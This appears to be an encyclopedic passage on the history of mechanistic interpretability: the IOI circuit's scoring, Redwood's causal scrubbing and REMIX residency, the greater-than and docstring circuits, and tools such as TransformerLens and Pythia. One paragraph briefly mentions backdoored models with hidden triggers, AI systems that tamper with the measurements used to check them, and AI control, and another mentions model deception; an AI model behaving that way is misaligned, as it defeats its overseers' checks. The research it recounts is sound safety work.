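Several groups contain heads that do much the same job, so the researchers worried that they had missed some name movers. To check, they removed the three they had found all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, when it should have collapsed if those were the only name movers.

Running path patching again on the damaged model showed why. Heads that had contributed little before now wrote "Mary" into the output. The team labeled the eight strongest as backup name movers, after excluding heads that already belonged to another group. Four of them look like ordinary name movers. The other four behave in different ways, including two that attend equally to Mary and John and copy both. The negative name movers also changed, and head 10.7 even began to favor the correct name.

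Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which randomly disabled parts of GPT-2 during training, might have led the model to develop backup parts. They had no direct evidence for this and did not know whether the effect occurred beyond the case they studied. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported something similar between whole attention layers in large language models, where a later layer seemed to take over when an earlier one was ablated. As a result, two natural measures of a part's importance agree less than one would expect: how much it writes directly toward the answer, and how much performance drops when it is ablated.

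### Scoring the circuit

The team proposed three criteria for a circuit. To run the circuit by itself, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts from the same template. This keeps, for instance, the information that a head is producing a name, but removes the information about which name it is.

The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so by this measure of faithfulness it recovered 87% of the behavior. Other researchers later re-tested this figure.

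A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model has two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. A researcher who finds one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness guards against this by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then checking that the two still perform alike. Formally, with C for the circuit, M for the model and F for the average logit difference, the quantity

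|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set of heads K in the circuit. In the two-circuit example, removing everything the researcher found leaves the circuit with nothing and the model working as before.

There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did removing one whole group at a time. But when the team built sets head by head to maximize the gap, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

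Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that also removing this head would change the result. Every head passed, but removing some changed the logit difference by as little as 1% of its original value.

Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, so by that measure it looks at least as good as the full circuit. Removing heads at random showed that it was incomplete, although both circuits did about equally badly under the head-by-head search.

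The researchers also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating Mary's name too should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John hands something over. The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and his coauthors acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

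In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the name-prediction circuit maybe the third example of a well-understood circuit in a real model. It became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used GPT-2 Small and the same task, partly to compare its findings with the published circuit. By then the circuit was familiar enough that GPT-5, in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), named several of its groups of heads, though it credited the work to Anthropic rather than Redwood.

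### Causal scrubbing

Wang's criteria test which heads matter, but they don't directly test descriptions of what each head does, such as the claim that a head carries the position of the first "John" and nothing else of use. In December 2022, another team at Redwood posted *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing such claims, on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and credited the IOI project as a strong inspiration. *Causal Scrubbing* criticized researchers for checking their explanations with whatever experiment suited the case. The team wanted a test that followed mechanically from the explanation.

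To use it, a researcher states a hypothesis in three parts:

- **G**, the model's computation drawn as a graph, where each node is a step and each arrow carries one step's result to another
- **I**, a smaller graph of steps that a person can understand
- **c**, a map that assigns each node of I to a node of G, so that every arrow in I has a matching arrow in G

If two inputs give the same value at a node of I, the hypothesis implies that the matching activations in G are interchangeable. Anything in G without a counterpart in I should not matter, so its activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows in the same run and measures how much worse the model performs.

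Take a network that reads three numbers and has to answer whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Its parts A, B and C each read all three numbers, and D combines their results into an answer. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, D takes "yes" from either, and C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "yes", the procedure runs from the output back to the input:

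1. D should represent "yes". Pick a random input with the same answer, say (1, 9, 2).
2. On (1, 9, 2), A should represent "no" and B should represent "yes". For A, pick any input whose first number is 3 or less, say (2, 7, 5). For B, pick any input whose second number is above 3, say (8, 4, 0). For C, pick anything, say (3, 1, 6).
3. Only the first number should matter to A. Keep the 2, take the other two numbers from another random input, and run A on, say, (2, 0, 9). In the same way, keep the 4 for B and run it on (7, 4, 1).
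4. Feed D the three resulting activations and compare its answer with "yes", the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

These swaps keep only the property of the original input that matters under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs "yes". If A also responds to the second number, some of these swaps will give D a misleading activation, and the loss will rise over many samples.

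*Causal scrubbing* takes replacement values from other inputs, on the grounds that zeros and averages can mislead. A part's average activation may be one that it never produces, and can have unpredictable effects on the rest of the network. An appendix describes a hypothetical model whose answers happen to go up whenever some irrelevant part is set to its average. Ablating the part this way would seem to do harm on data where the model already guesses too high, and to help where it guesses too low. A value from another input avoids the problem because it is typical of the part's activations but unrelated to the current input.

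### Loss recovered

The result is a single percentage:

loss recovered = (random baseline − scrubbed loss) / (random baseline − model's loss)

If the random baseline has a loss of 1.0, the model's own loss is 0.2 and the scrubbed model's loss is 0.6, the hypothesis recovers (1.0 − 0.6) / (1.0 − 0.2), or 50%, of the loss. A hypothesis that explains everything should score 100%. The figure can be negative or exceed 100%, and Redwood's researchers warned against reading it as a true fraction.

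Redwood set the baseline by shuffling the correct answers among the model's outputs. This gives a higher loss than a cautious guess would, because confident wrong answers raise the loss sharply. A middling percentage can therefore still mean very poor performance, as it did in the parentheses experiment.

### Testing the parenthesis classifier

Redwood had earlier trained a tiny transformer to classify whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and worked out by hand how it seemed to do this. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that is not open. According to the team's explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 both check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, while head 2.1 checks the nesting.

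The team tested a series of hypotheses, all claiming that only these three heads pass important information directly to the output. When the team also specified in detail how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. Doing this for 2.1 instead recovered 84%, and doing it for all three recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. The test of the most detailed one combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run. Redwood Research concluded that its explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, either because it missed some paths or because it misidentified the features.

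At 72%, the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. Always giving the same probability, based on how common balanced strings are, would do better, with a loss of about 0.57. The team still considered the explanation meaningful. They expected that making the model's outputs less overconfident would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues admitted that their sense of how well they understood the model sometimes had not matched its score. They also invited readers to try the method in person at REMIX, Redwood's residency program.

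### Testing induction heads

The other test used a two-layer language model without MLPs, in which two heads looked like induction heads. *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* describes the test step by step. One example is a text about the Dursleys, whose name is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" and "urs" appear a second time, an induction head should help the model predict "ley".

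The team selected tokens after which induction tends to be useful and measured the model's loss on the next token. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they fed the two heads a different text. They used this higher loss as their zero point, instead of the loss with shuffled answers, so the percentages measure how much of the 0.053 gap a hypothesis closes. These percentages can't be compared with those for the parentheses.

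The starting hypothesis was the standard mechanism, in which the induction head's query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and its key depends only on what the previous-token head has copied there. This hypothesis restored 35%. Testing the three claims separately showed that the claim about queries was the weakest.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
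|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus matching on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads replaced by a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The researchers based each refinement on a guess about what scrubbing had destroyed. First-layer heads often attend partly to their own position, which changes a token's representation in a predictable way, so the researchers preserved this typical effect. Next, they allowed for matches on more than one token, as when both "D" and "urs" recur.

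The researchers then noticed three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token, a pattern that averaging had obscured. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unchanged raised the score to 91%, but explained less about how they work. The final version treats the three heads as if they attended only to the current token. In the first layer this should give almost the same output, because copies of a token carry the same content. The score fell to 86%, but the explanation was more definite.

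The textbook account therefore leaves out a good deal, at least in this model. This may not have surprised the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper. When Redwood described the experiment to some of them, their guesses at the score were roughly right.

### Why a high score does not confirm an explanation

A low causal scrubbing score is a reason to reject a hypothesis or make it less specific, but a high score is much weaker evidence in its favor. Redwood Research described several ways a wrong explanation can score high.

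If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which of them a part of the model detects, because it tests whether inputs fall into the right groups, and both features produce the same groups. It also can't make a swap that requires an input missing from the dataset.

A bad hypothesis can also score better because it omits part of the circuit. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit reduce the model's preference for the correct name. If a hypothesis omits them, scrubbing breaks their link to the current sentence, and the name movers may appear to explain more of the performance than they do. Scrubbing can also improve performance when a model's errors reinforce one another, because sampling the parts independently spreads these errors over different inputs. The scrubbed model can then do better than an accurate explanation would predict.

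As a remedy, Redwood's researchers proposed letting an adversary add detail to someone else's hypothesis wherever this would change the score most. The adversary could then expose anything important that the original explanation had overlooked. The researchers expected later arguments to overturn some explanations that had passed, and did not claim that any single test would be conclusive.

### Causal abstraction

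Researchers at Stanford had been developing a closely related method, causal abstraction, since 2020. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes its use on transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Like causal scrubbing, causal abstraction maps a simple graph onto a network and swaps activations between inputs. But some of its swaps are meant to change the answer, and the researcher checks that the network's output changes as the graph predicts. In the small network above, a test might give A an activation for "yes" when both numbers are too low, and check that the final answer becomes "yes". Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave performance unchanged, and makes them along every path at once. Stanford's researchers noted that someone has to come up with the right hypothesis to test, a limitation that also applies to Redwood's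 method. Geiger (2025) described both methods, along with path patching, in one mathematical framework.

### The authors' second thoughts

A few months after the post, one of its authors wrote in the comments that he regretted having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. Experiments on induction and the parenthesis classifier had produced scores such as 20% and 50%. He could not tell whether those were good or bad, or whether the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. He thought it plausible that existing explanations were good enough for making AI systems safe, and also plausible that they were too incomplete to be useful.

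He proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them. A researcher might use one to construct inputs that fool the model, or to tell which of two mechanisms the model is using. Researchers would still use causal scrubbing to guide their search for an explanation, but they would judge the project by whether they succeeded at the task. He compared this to the way developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by whether they write well.

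Shlegeris was harsher in a later review. He still thought the score was by far the most reasonable measure available, and he considered the negative results the main contribution. The team had also applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit, with results he called mediocre. By then he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model bigger than a toy, and he wished Redwood had never tried to. The results had helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research. He thought few other researchers had adopted the method because it was tedious to implement and made their explanations look bad.

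A commenter on the same page partly disagreed, having applied causal scrubbing to the modular-addition network and found that Nanda's explanation held up quite well. Other people had used similar tests to check their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These models were all small, so the results don't contradict Shlegeris's main claim.

Some later work has judged interpretability tools by their practical use, much as the first comment suggested. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

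## The REMIX residency and Redwood's departure from interpretability

On 27 October 2022, Redwood Research invited applications to the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), shortly before it published the name-prediction circuit and causal scrubbing. Redwood wanted to bring a few dozen people to Berkeley over the winter to explain many behaviors of language models in parallel. By the first half of 2023, it was already moving away from that kind of research.

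### Terms and aims

Redwood Research expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, mostly in December and January. It offered to pay for their housing, travel and time. A commenter asked how large the stipend was, but nobody replied there with a figure. Redwood's later page about the program doesn't give a final headcount, so 30 to 50 is only the planned number.

Applicants had to be comfortable with Python and linear algebra but didn't need a background in interpretability. Redwood particularly wanted people who had done experiments in another field, such as economics, biology or physics, because participants would spend most of their time designing experiments and analyzing results. Candidates took programming tests and then had an interview. Redwood could not guarantee work visas, which made it harder for people outside the United States to come.

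Redwood wanted the program to produce many more examples of explained model behaviors, because it had explained only a handful and did not know how often its findings would hold for other tasks or models. It also hoped to hire some of the participants, and it wanted practice in case someone eventually needed to run a huge collaborative project on AI alignment. Shlegeris believed that the research alone would probably justify the program, but he admitted there were strong reasons to doubt this, and said that training people and gaining experience were part of the reason for going ahead.

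Redwood Research came to think that a large group of newcomers could produce worthwhile results because of causal scrubbing. Until then, it had expected such work to be unreliable, because researchers had no clear standard of evidence for an explanation. Causal scrubbing could not confirm an explanation, but Redwood expected it to make reviewing everyone's work much faster. Participants could explore a model however they liked, but Redwood planned to require them to apply causal scrubbing to any serious result before internal review.

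### What participants did

Redwood planned the first week as a course, with pair programming and prepared exercises. On Monday, participants would learn to use its software for analyzing model internals. They would reproduce results on induction heads on Tuesday and test them with causal scrubbing on Wednesday. They would work on the parenthesis classifier on Thursday and the name-prediction circuit on Friday. The exercises would repeat parts of nearly all the interpretability work Redwood was about to publish.

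For the remaining weeks, the residents would work in small groups directed by Redwood's staff. Each group would pick a behavior, usually in GPT-2 Small, and look for patterns in the model that suggested how it produced that behavior. The group would then write down a hypothesis, test it and make it more precise. Groups would also present their findings and criticize one another's. A Redwood researcher described the work as a cycle of having a hunch, designing a test and finding out that the hunch was partly right. Having a hunch was often easy, but testing it fairly was hard because a test could rule out an idea that was correct but incomplete.

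### How GPT-2 Small predicts a later year

The clearest result from REMIX is a circuit for comparing numbers, described by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They credit the program in a footnote and thank Redwood for providing ideas, techniques and collaborations. Michael Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam and Ollie Liu at the University of Southern California. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the name-prediction circuit, supervised them during an internship.

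They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by adding up the probability it gave to later years and subtracting the probability it gave to the start year and earlier ones. Over 10,000 sentences, the average score was 81.7%, where 100% would mean that the model gave all its probability to later years.

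Hanna and his coauthors used path patching to find the parts responsible, with a second version of each sentence in which the start year ended in 01. Almost any year is later than 1701, so a part that receives this version should start to favor years that are too early for the original sentence. Working backward from the output, they found seven attention heads and the last four MLPs (layers 8 to 11).

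The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs then do the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all years after the start year, while the one in layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50. The MLP in layer 8 works mainly through the other three. Cutting its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, while cutting its routes through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%. This explanation went further than that of the name-prediction team, which had left the later MLPs unexplained.

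To test the circuit, the researchers gave the real sentence to the paths inside it and the 01 version to everything else. The score was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the full model's. When they swapped the two versions, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave impossible years more probability than possible ones.

They also looked inside the MLP in layer 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Most had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because each one always raises and lowers the scores of the same years, and its activation changes only the size of the effect. It can't move the cutoff from 32 to 60 when the start year changes. But the sum of the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of the right cutoff, and adding more made it sharper.

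It is less clear how the neurons come to combine so well. The start years lie in order along a curve in the model's activations, which looks like a natural basis for comparing them, but Hanna and colleagues could not show that the model uses this ordering. Deleting the directions that contain the curve changed little. The model still scored 64.7% after they removed all the information about the year that a linear method could read from the heads' output.

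They then tried other prompts to see whether the circuit was specific to sentences about how long something lasted. Here are some of them, with 32 filled in as the number to compare:

| Prompt | Prediction | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Later years | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Higher prices | Recovers 88.9% |
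| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Higher numbers | Recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with another MLP and two more heads |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Later years, which is wrong | The model uses the same circuit |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32, which is wrong | The model uses other heads and MLPs |

The circuit also works on sentences other than those the researchers used to find it, but the model uses it in some places where it should not and fails to use it in others where it would help. The MLPs might only hold a memorized list of the years that follow each start year. Hanna and his coauthors placed the mechanism somewhere between memorization and a general understanding of numbers. Their main results come from path patching and include no causal scrubbing score, although causal scrubbing was supposed to be the program's common standard.

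### Other work from the program

A second project is known from Nanda's recording of one of his advising calls with REMIX teams, which he published. In *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, he gives feedback to Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain, who were studying how GPT-2 Small memorizes text. Their project was still in progress at the time of the call.

Redwood's page on REMIX doesn't name the participants or list their projects. The remaining evidence is in footnotes and acknowledgments, which miss any project that a team never wrote up, or that it published without mentioning the program. Finding one good paper therefore shows only that REMIX produced at least one. It doesn't show whether most groups produced something useful, or how much each result cost.

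### "Is" or "was"

In the announcement itself, Shlegeris had expressed serious doubt about studying behaviors such as name prediction, which Redwood had chosen because they looked easy to explain. He called this approach "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where it is easiest to look. He suspected that models mostly rely on huge piles of correlations and rules of thumb, and cited early work on how they choose between "is" and "was" as evidence.

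His colleague Ryan Greenblatt did that work, and Redwood never published most of it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded years later. Greenblatt studied small language models with two to four layers. He focused on the choice between "is" and "was" because it made up a relatively large part of the models' loss, not because he expected a neat answer.

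He rewrote models as sums of terms. First-order terms give the effect of each earlier word by itself, second-order terms give the effect of pairs of words beyond what each contributes alone, and higher-order terms cover larger combinations. He then read a vast amount of web text as he tried to work out what each group of terms was doing and which ones he could drop. The higher orders quickly required a great deal of computation. He got furthest with custom models designed to be easier to split into these terms.

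He found many small heuristics. A model might add up evidence from individual words, subtract a correction for certain pairs, attend slightly more to capitalized words, and then adjust the result with an MLP in ways he couldn't summarize. He saw no simple way to write all this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

Greenblatt concluded from this that researchers who look for understandable parts of a model can easily mistake one of them for the whole explanation. If changing a part changes the model's answer, that part belongs to the mechanism, but it may account for only a small share of the effect, with a long tail of other mechanisms accounting for the rest.

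Without a paper, nobody outside Redwood can check the study. Greenblatt also cautioned that the models were small and that larger ones might differ in some ways, though he mostly did not expect them to be easier to understand.

### Why Redwood left

According to the podcast, Redwood's confidence in interpretability first fell after it used causal scrubbing in late 2022 to test several published explanations, including its own. The scores were much lower than Shlegeris had expected. Greenblatt felt that the literature had led him to overestimate how much researchers understood, though he acknowledged that he might have read it carelessly.

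Shlegeris remembers his doubts becoming acute around December 2022, during a week's break in the interpretability program he was helping to run. He walked around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. The October announcement supports him to some extent, since Shlegeris was already writing about streetlights and "is" versus "was".

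The pair then listed problems that required looking inside a model. For many of them, the best first project did not involve explaining the model in human terms. In early 2023 they worked on detecting backdoors at runtime. Backdoors are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They began with elaborate methods that drew partly on causal scrubbing, but simple baselines did better. Simple methods also did better in a project on catching AI systems that tamper with the measurements used to check them. Redwood then turned to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

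*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay from the same year, offers some outside support. It suggests that Redwood may have stopped working on interpretability because most of what people wanted from it was easier to achieve by other means.

Shlegeris later thought Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, and Greenblatt found that view fairly reasonable. They blamed themselves as well as the field. Greenblatt thought many of their mistakes, such as spending too long building infrastructure and giving up on things too late, came from not yet being very good researchers. Shlegeris wished they had behaved more like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting what they saw. Both were recalling events from years earlier, after finding more success with another subject, and others who were at Redwood might tell the story differently.

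### The case for continuing

When Redwood announced REMIX, it argued that mature interpretability might expose deception that a model's behavior would not reveal. It also pointed out that almost no interesting model behavior had been explained yet, and that its own attempts to find explanations had already led to causal scrubbing. Low scores suggest that the goal was further away than Redwood had hoped, but they don't refute this argument.

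Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated the field's usefulness in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written discussion posted on LessWrong in December. Greenblatt and Shlegeris took the skeptical side against Nanda, and Oliver Habryka moderated. Nanda agreed that the field was not yet practically useful, but he thought induction heads ruled out the worst case, in which everything inside a model is incomprehensible. The skeptics answered that code performing only textbook induction would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of what such a head contributes.

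Much of the argument was about how complete an explanation has to be. Greenblatt wanted explanations to recover about 99% of a large model's performance, because a slightly less complete one could miss the abilities that make the model dangerous. As a hypothetical example, suppose that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7.0, an older model has a loss of 2.1 and a newer one has a loss of 2.0. An explanation that recovers 98% of the newer model's improvement over guessing also has a loss of 2.1, so it may cover only what the older model could already do. Greenblatt roughly estimated that recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5.

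Nanda found this compelling but doubted that researchers needed anything like 99%. The newer model might differ mainly in a few crucial places, which they could study directly. Some of the missing performance might also come from the test itself, because ablation puts a network into states it never normally enters. The skeptics saw no reason to assume the test was at fault when the explanation could be wrong.

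His best example of a well-explained part was head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the negative name movers from Redwood's circuit. Researchers he had mentored accounted for 77% of its effect on ordinary text by treating it as a head that suppresses copying. A more specific explanation accounted for only 30% to 40%. One of the skeptics said he would not call that complete.

As a harder test, Shlegeris suggested finding a task that small models can't do, then finding a circuit that keeps 80% of a large model's advantage on it. He expected Nanda's students to fail but thought they should try. Both sides liked the idea of using interpretability on practical questions, such as why a model refuses a request, as long as researchers compared the results with those of simpler methods. The two sides never agreed on the main claims, but the skeptics still considered the field a reasonable bet for some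 resources.

In the comments, John Wentworth accepted the need for high precision but not for a full explanation. He considered it useful progress to show that a few variables determine some part of a model's behavior, because this rules out everything else as a cause. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research was already trying to do this, but that nobody could get to 99% with only a few parts, even for a single behavior.

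Nanda later moved closer to the skeptics' view. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of completely reverse-engineering models and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many for AI safety.

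## TransformerLens and small open models

Redwood planned to teach the REMIX residents its own software for looking inside models. People working elsewhere needed tools they could download and models that would run on whatever hardware they had. Nanda's open-source library, TransformerLens, let them set up an experiment in a few lines of code. If the model was small enough, the experiment took seconds or minutes on a free GPU.

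### Reading and changing activations

Nanda first called the TransformerLens library EasyTransformer. Its repository dates from 26 August 2022, eleven days after he posted his grokking results. The published code for Redwood's name-prediction circuit uses the early version.

TransformerLens puts a hook point around every activation, and researchers can attach functions to these hook points. The model computes the activation, passes it to the function, and continues with the value the function returns. A function that returns nothing can record the activation without changing it. PyTorch, the general-purpose library TransformerLens is built on, also has hooks, but they attach to whole layers. Hook points can reach values inside a layer, such as a head's attention pattern.

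In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda uses a short function to ablate head 0.8 of GPT-2 Small while the model runs on one sentence, which raises the loss from 4.00 to 5.45.

The library also loads many models into one common structure, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on another model by changing its name in the code. Nanda's notebook looks for induction heads in GPT-2 Small by giving it a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measuring how much each head attends 49 places back. Head 5.5, which is also in Redwood's circuit, scores extremely high. He then runs the same code on DistilGPT-2, a version with half as many layers. But code that handles so many models is hard to read, so Nanda recommended that people start with a separate, simpler implementation of GPT-2.

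Loading a model in TransformerLens also simplifies its weights without changing what it computes, which can make some of its properties easier to see. In GPT-2 Small, it reveals an output bias that favors "John" over "Mary" by about 1.3 logits whatever the prompt. Other things being equal, this makes "John" 3.7 times as likely as "Mary". The bias is about a third as large as the effect of the name-prediction circuit, so a researcher who only used prompts with the answer "John" could mistake the bias for an effect of the circuit.

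### Activation patching in code

The notebook's main example runs activation patching on the name-prediction task. In simplified form, the code is:

```
opening   = "After John and Mary went to the store, "
clean     = opening + "Mary gave a bottle of milk to"
corrupted = opening + "John gave a bottle of milk to"
```

diff(logits) = logits["John"] - logits["Mary"]

clean_logits, saved = run_with_cache(clean)     # keep every activation
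corrupted_logits    = run(corrupted)

for each layer:
    for each position in the prompt:

        hook(stream):
            stream[position] = saved[layer][position]
            return stream

        patched_logits = run_with_hooks(corrupted, hook at start of layer)

        score[layer, position] =
            (diff(patched_logits) - diff(corrupted_logits))
            / (diff(clean_logits) - diff(corrupted_logits))
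```

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The logit difference was 4.28 on the clean prompt and −2.74 on the corrupted one, so a patch that brought it to 0.77 would score 0.5.

The loops run the model about 200 times. In the early layers, only the second occurrence of a name matters, because it is the only word that differs between the prompts. The information stays there until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the end of the sentence. These layers contain the S-inhibition heads that Redwood identified.

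### Four sets of models

| Models | Parameters | Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | Internet text | General text prediction |
| Nanda's 12 toy models | About 1 to 13 million, without embeddings | 80% web text, 20% Python code | Finding circuits in models with one to four layers |
| Pythia, 16 models | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile, a public collection of English text | Comparing models across size and training |
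| TinyStories models | 1 to 33 million | Simple stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Finding how small a model can be and still write coherent English |

OpenAI released only the finished version of GPT-2 Small, so researchers can't use it to study how circuits for tasks such as name prediction form during training. Researchers at Stanford trained replicas from five random starting points and saved 600 intermediate copies of each, called checkpoints.

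Nanda's toy models come in three versions at each depth: one with only attention, one with ordinary MLPs, and one with MLPs whose activation function Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Models of the same depth started from the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order, which makes it easier to tell what difference the MLPs make. Researchers can also look for tasks that become possible when a model has one more layer. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, so a standard layer has about 1 million weights in its attention heads and another 2 million in its MLP, if it has one. The parameter range in the table is based on these figures.

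*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of models for studying how language models change with training and size. Most of the team was at EleutherAI, the nonprofit where Stander worked. They trained models of eight sizes on about 300 billion tokens each, in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints of every model. They trained a second set of eight on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate texts removed. They also released tools to reconstruct the exact training data each model received at any step.

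These records let researchers study how particular training data affects a model. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's place in the training order did not affect how likely a model was to memorize it. They also retrained the last 7% or 21% of the run from earlier checkpoints, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and this reduced gender bias on the test they targeted.

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) of Microsoft asked why models of around 125 million parameters struggled to write more than a few coherent words. They suspected that the models had to absorb too many facts and subjects along with the language itself. To test this, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories that a three- or four-year-old could understand. They required each story to include three random words because the stories were otherwise too repetitive.

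Models with under 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories several paragraphs long. One test prompt describes how Lily, who likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog and is refused, and ends with "so instead she asked". A model with 33 million parameters continued "her dad for a cat", while one with 2.5 million had her ask her mother for a dog again. Eldan and Li also found that their smallest models had heads with clear attention patterns and neurons that responded to words with a common role in the sentence. They based this on interpreting visualized activations, which is weaker evidence than a circuit tested with ablations.

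### What fits on a free GPU

The free version of Colab has typically offered an Nvidia T4, a GPU with 16 GB of memory. The weights of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters at 4 bytes each, take up about 0.5 GB, or 3% of that. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and doesn't fit, since it needs 24 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. The next largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, needs 13.8 GB at the same precision, which leaves little room for anything else.

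Saved activations also take up memory. GPT-2 Small accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and at that length the attention patterns of its 144 heads alone use about 0.6 GB at 4 bytes per number, more than the model's weights. TransformerLens therefore lets researchers save only the activations they need and stop the run at a chosen layer.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running a finished one. EleutherAI used 32 A100 GPUs at a time even for the 70-million-parameter model, so most outsiders could study how such models develop during training only because EleutherAI had published the checkpoints. TinyStories models were an exception, since they typically took less than a day to train on a single GPU.

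### A circuit for Python docstrings

In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied one of Nanda's toy models. They did the work in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS under Nanda's supervision and relied heavily on TransformerLens. They chose the docstring task by looking for Python code on which the four-layer attention-only model did much better than the three-layer one.

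A docstring is a description of a function inside its code. In one common style, it lists the function's arguments in order:

```
def port(self, load, size, files, last):
    """oil column piece

    :param load: crime population
    :param size: unit dark
    :param
```

The next word should be "files". The model was right about 75% of the time on examples like this, with random words for the names and descriptions. It could find the answer by looking up what follows "size" in the definition, or by counting that this is the third line and taking the third argument. The researchers were fairly sure that it did both. To isolate the first method, they added arguments to the definition so that counting would give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing.

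They then made three corrupted versions of each prompt. One replaced "files" in the definition, another replaced the two earlier arguments in the definition, and the third replaced the same two arguments in the docstring. For each version, they patched activations from the corrupted run into the original run, first in the residual stream to find where the missing information mattered, then in individual heads to find which ones moved it. Each experiment used 50 prompts.

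The results suggest that the model finds "files" in four steps:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma after it. Head 2.0 copies this from the comma to "files", so the residual stream at "files" now shows that it follows "size".
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. From the last "param", it attends to "size", which followed the previous "param", and copies information about it to the end of the prompt.
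3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the matching information about "size" to attend from the end of the prompt to "files" in the definition.
4. The same two heads copy "files" into the prediction.

Head 1.4 therefore behaves differently in different contexts. The researchers tested this with short sequences of random words between two copies of a special token. When the token was "param", the head attended to the word after the first copy, as an induction head would. When it was a comma, the head attended to the last few tokens. With most other words, it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests it was inactive. When researchers later sorted about 5 million rows of the head's attention patterns, they found many more behaviors.

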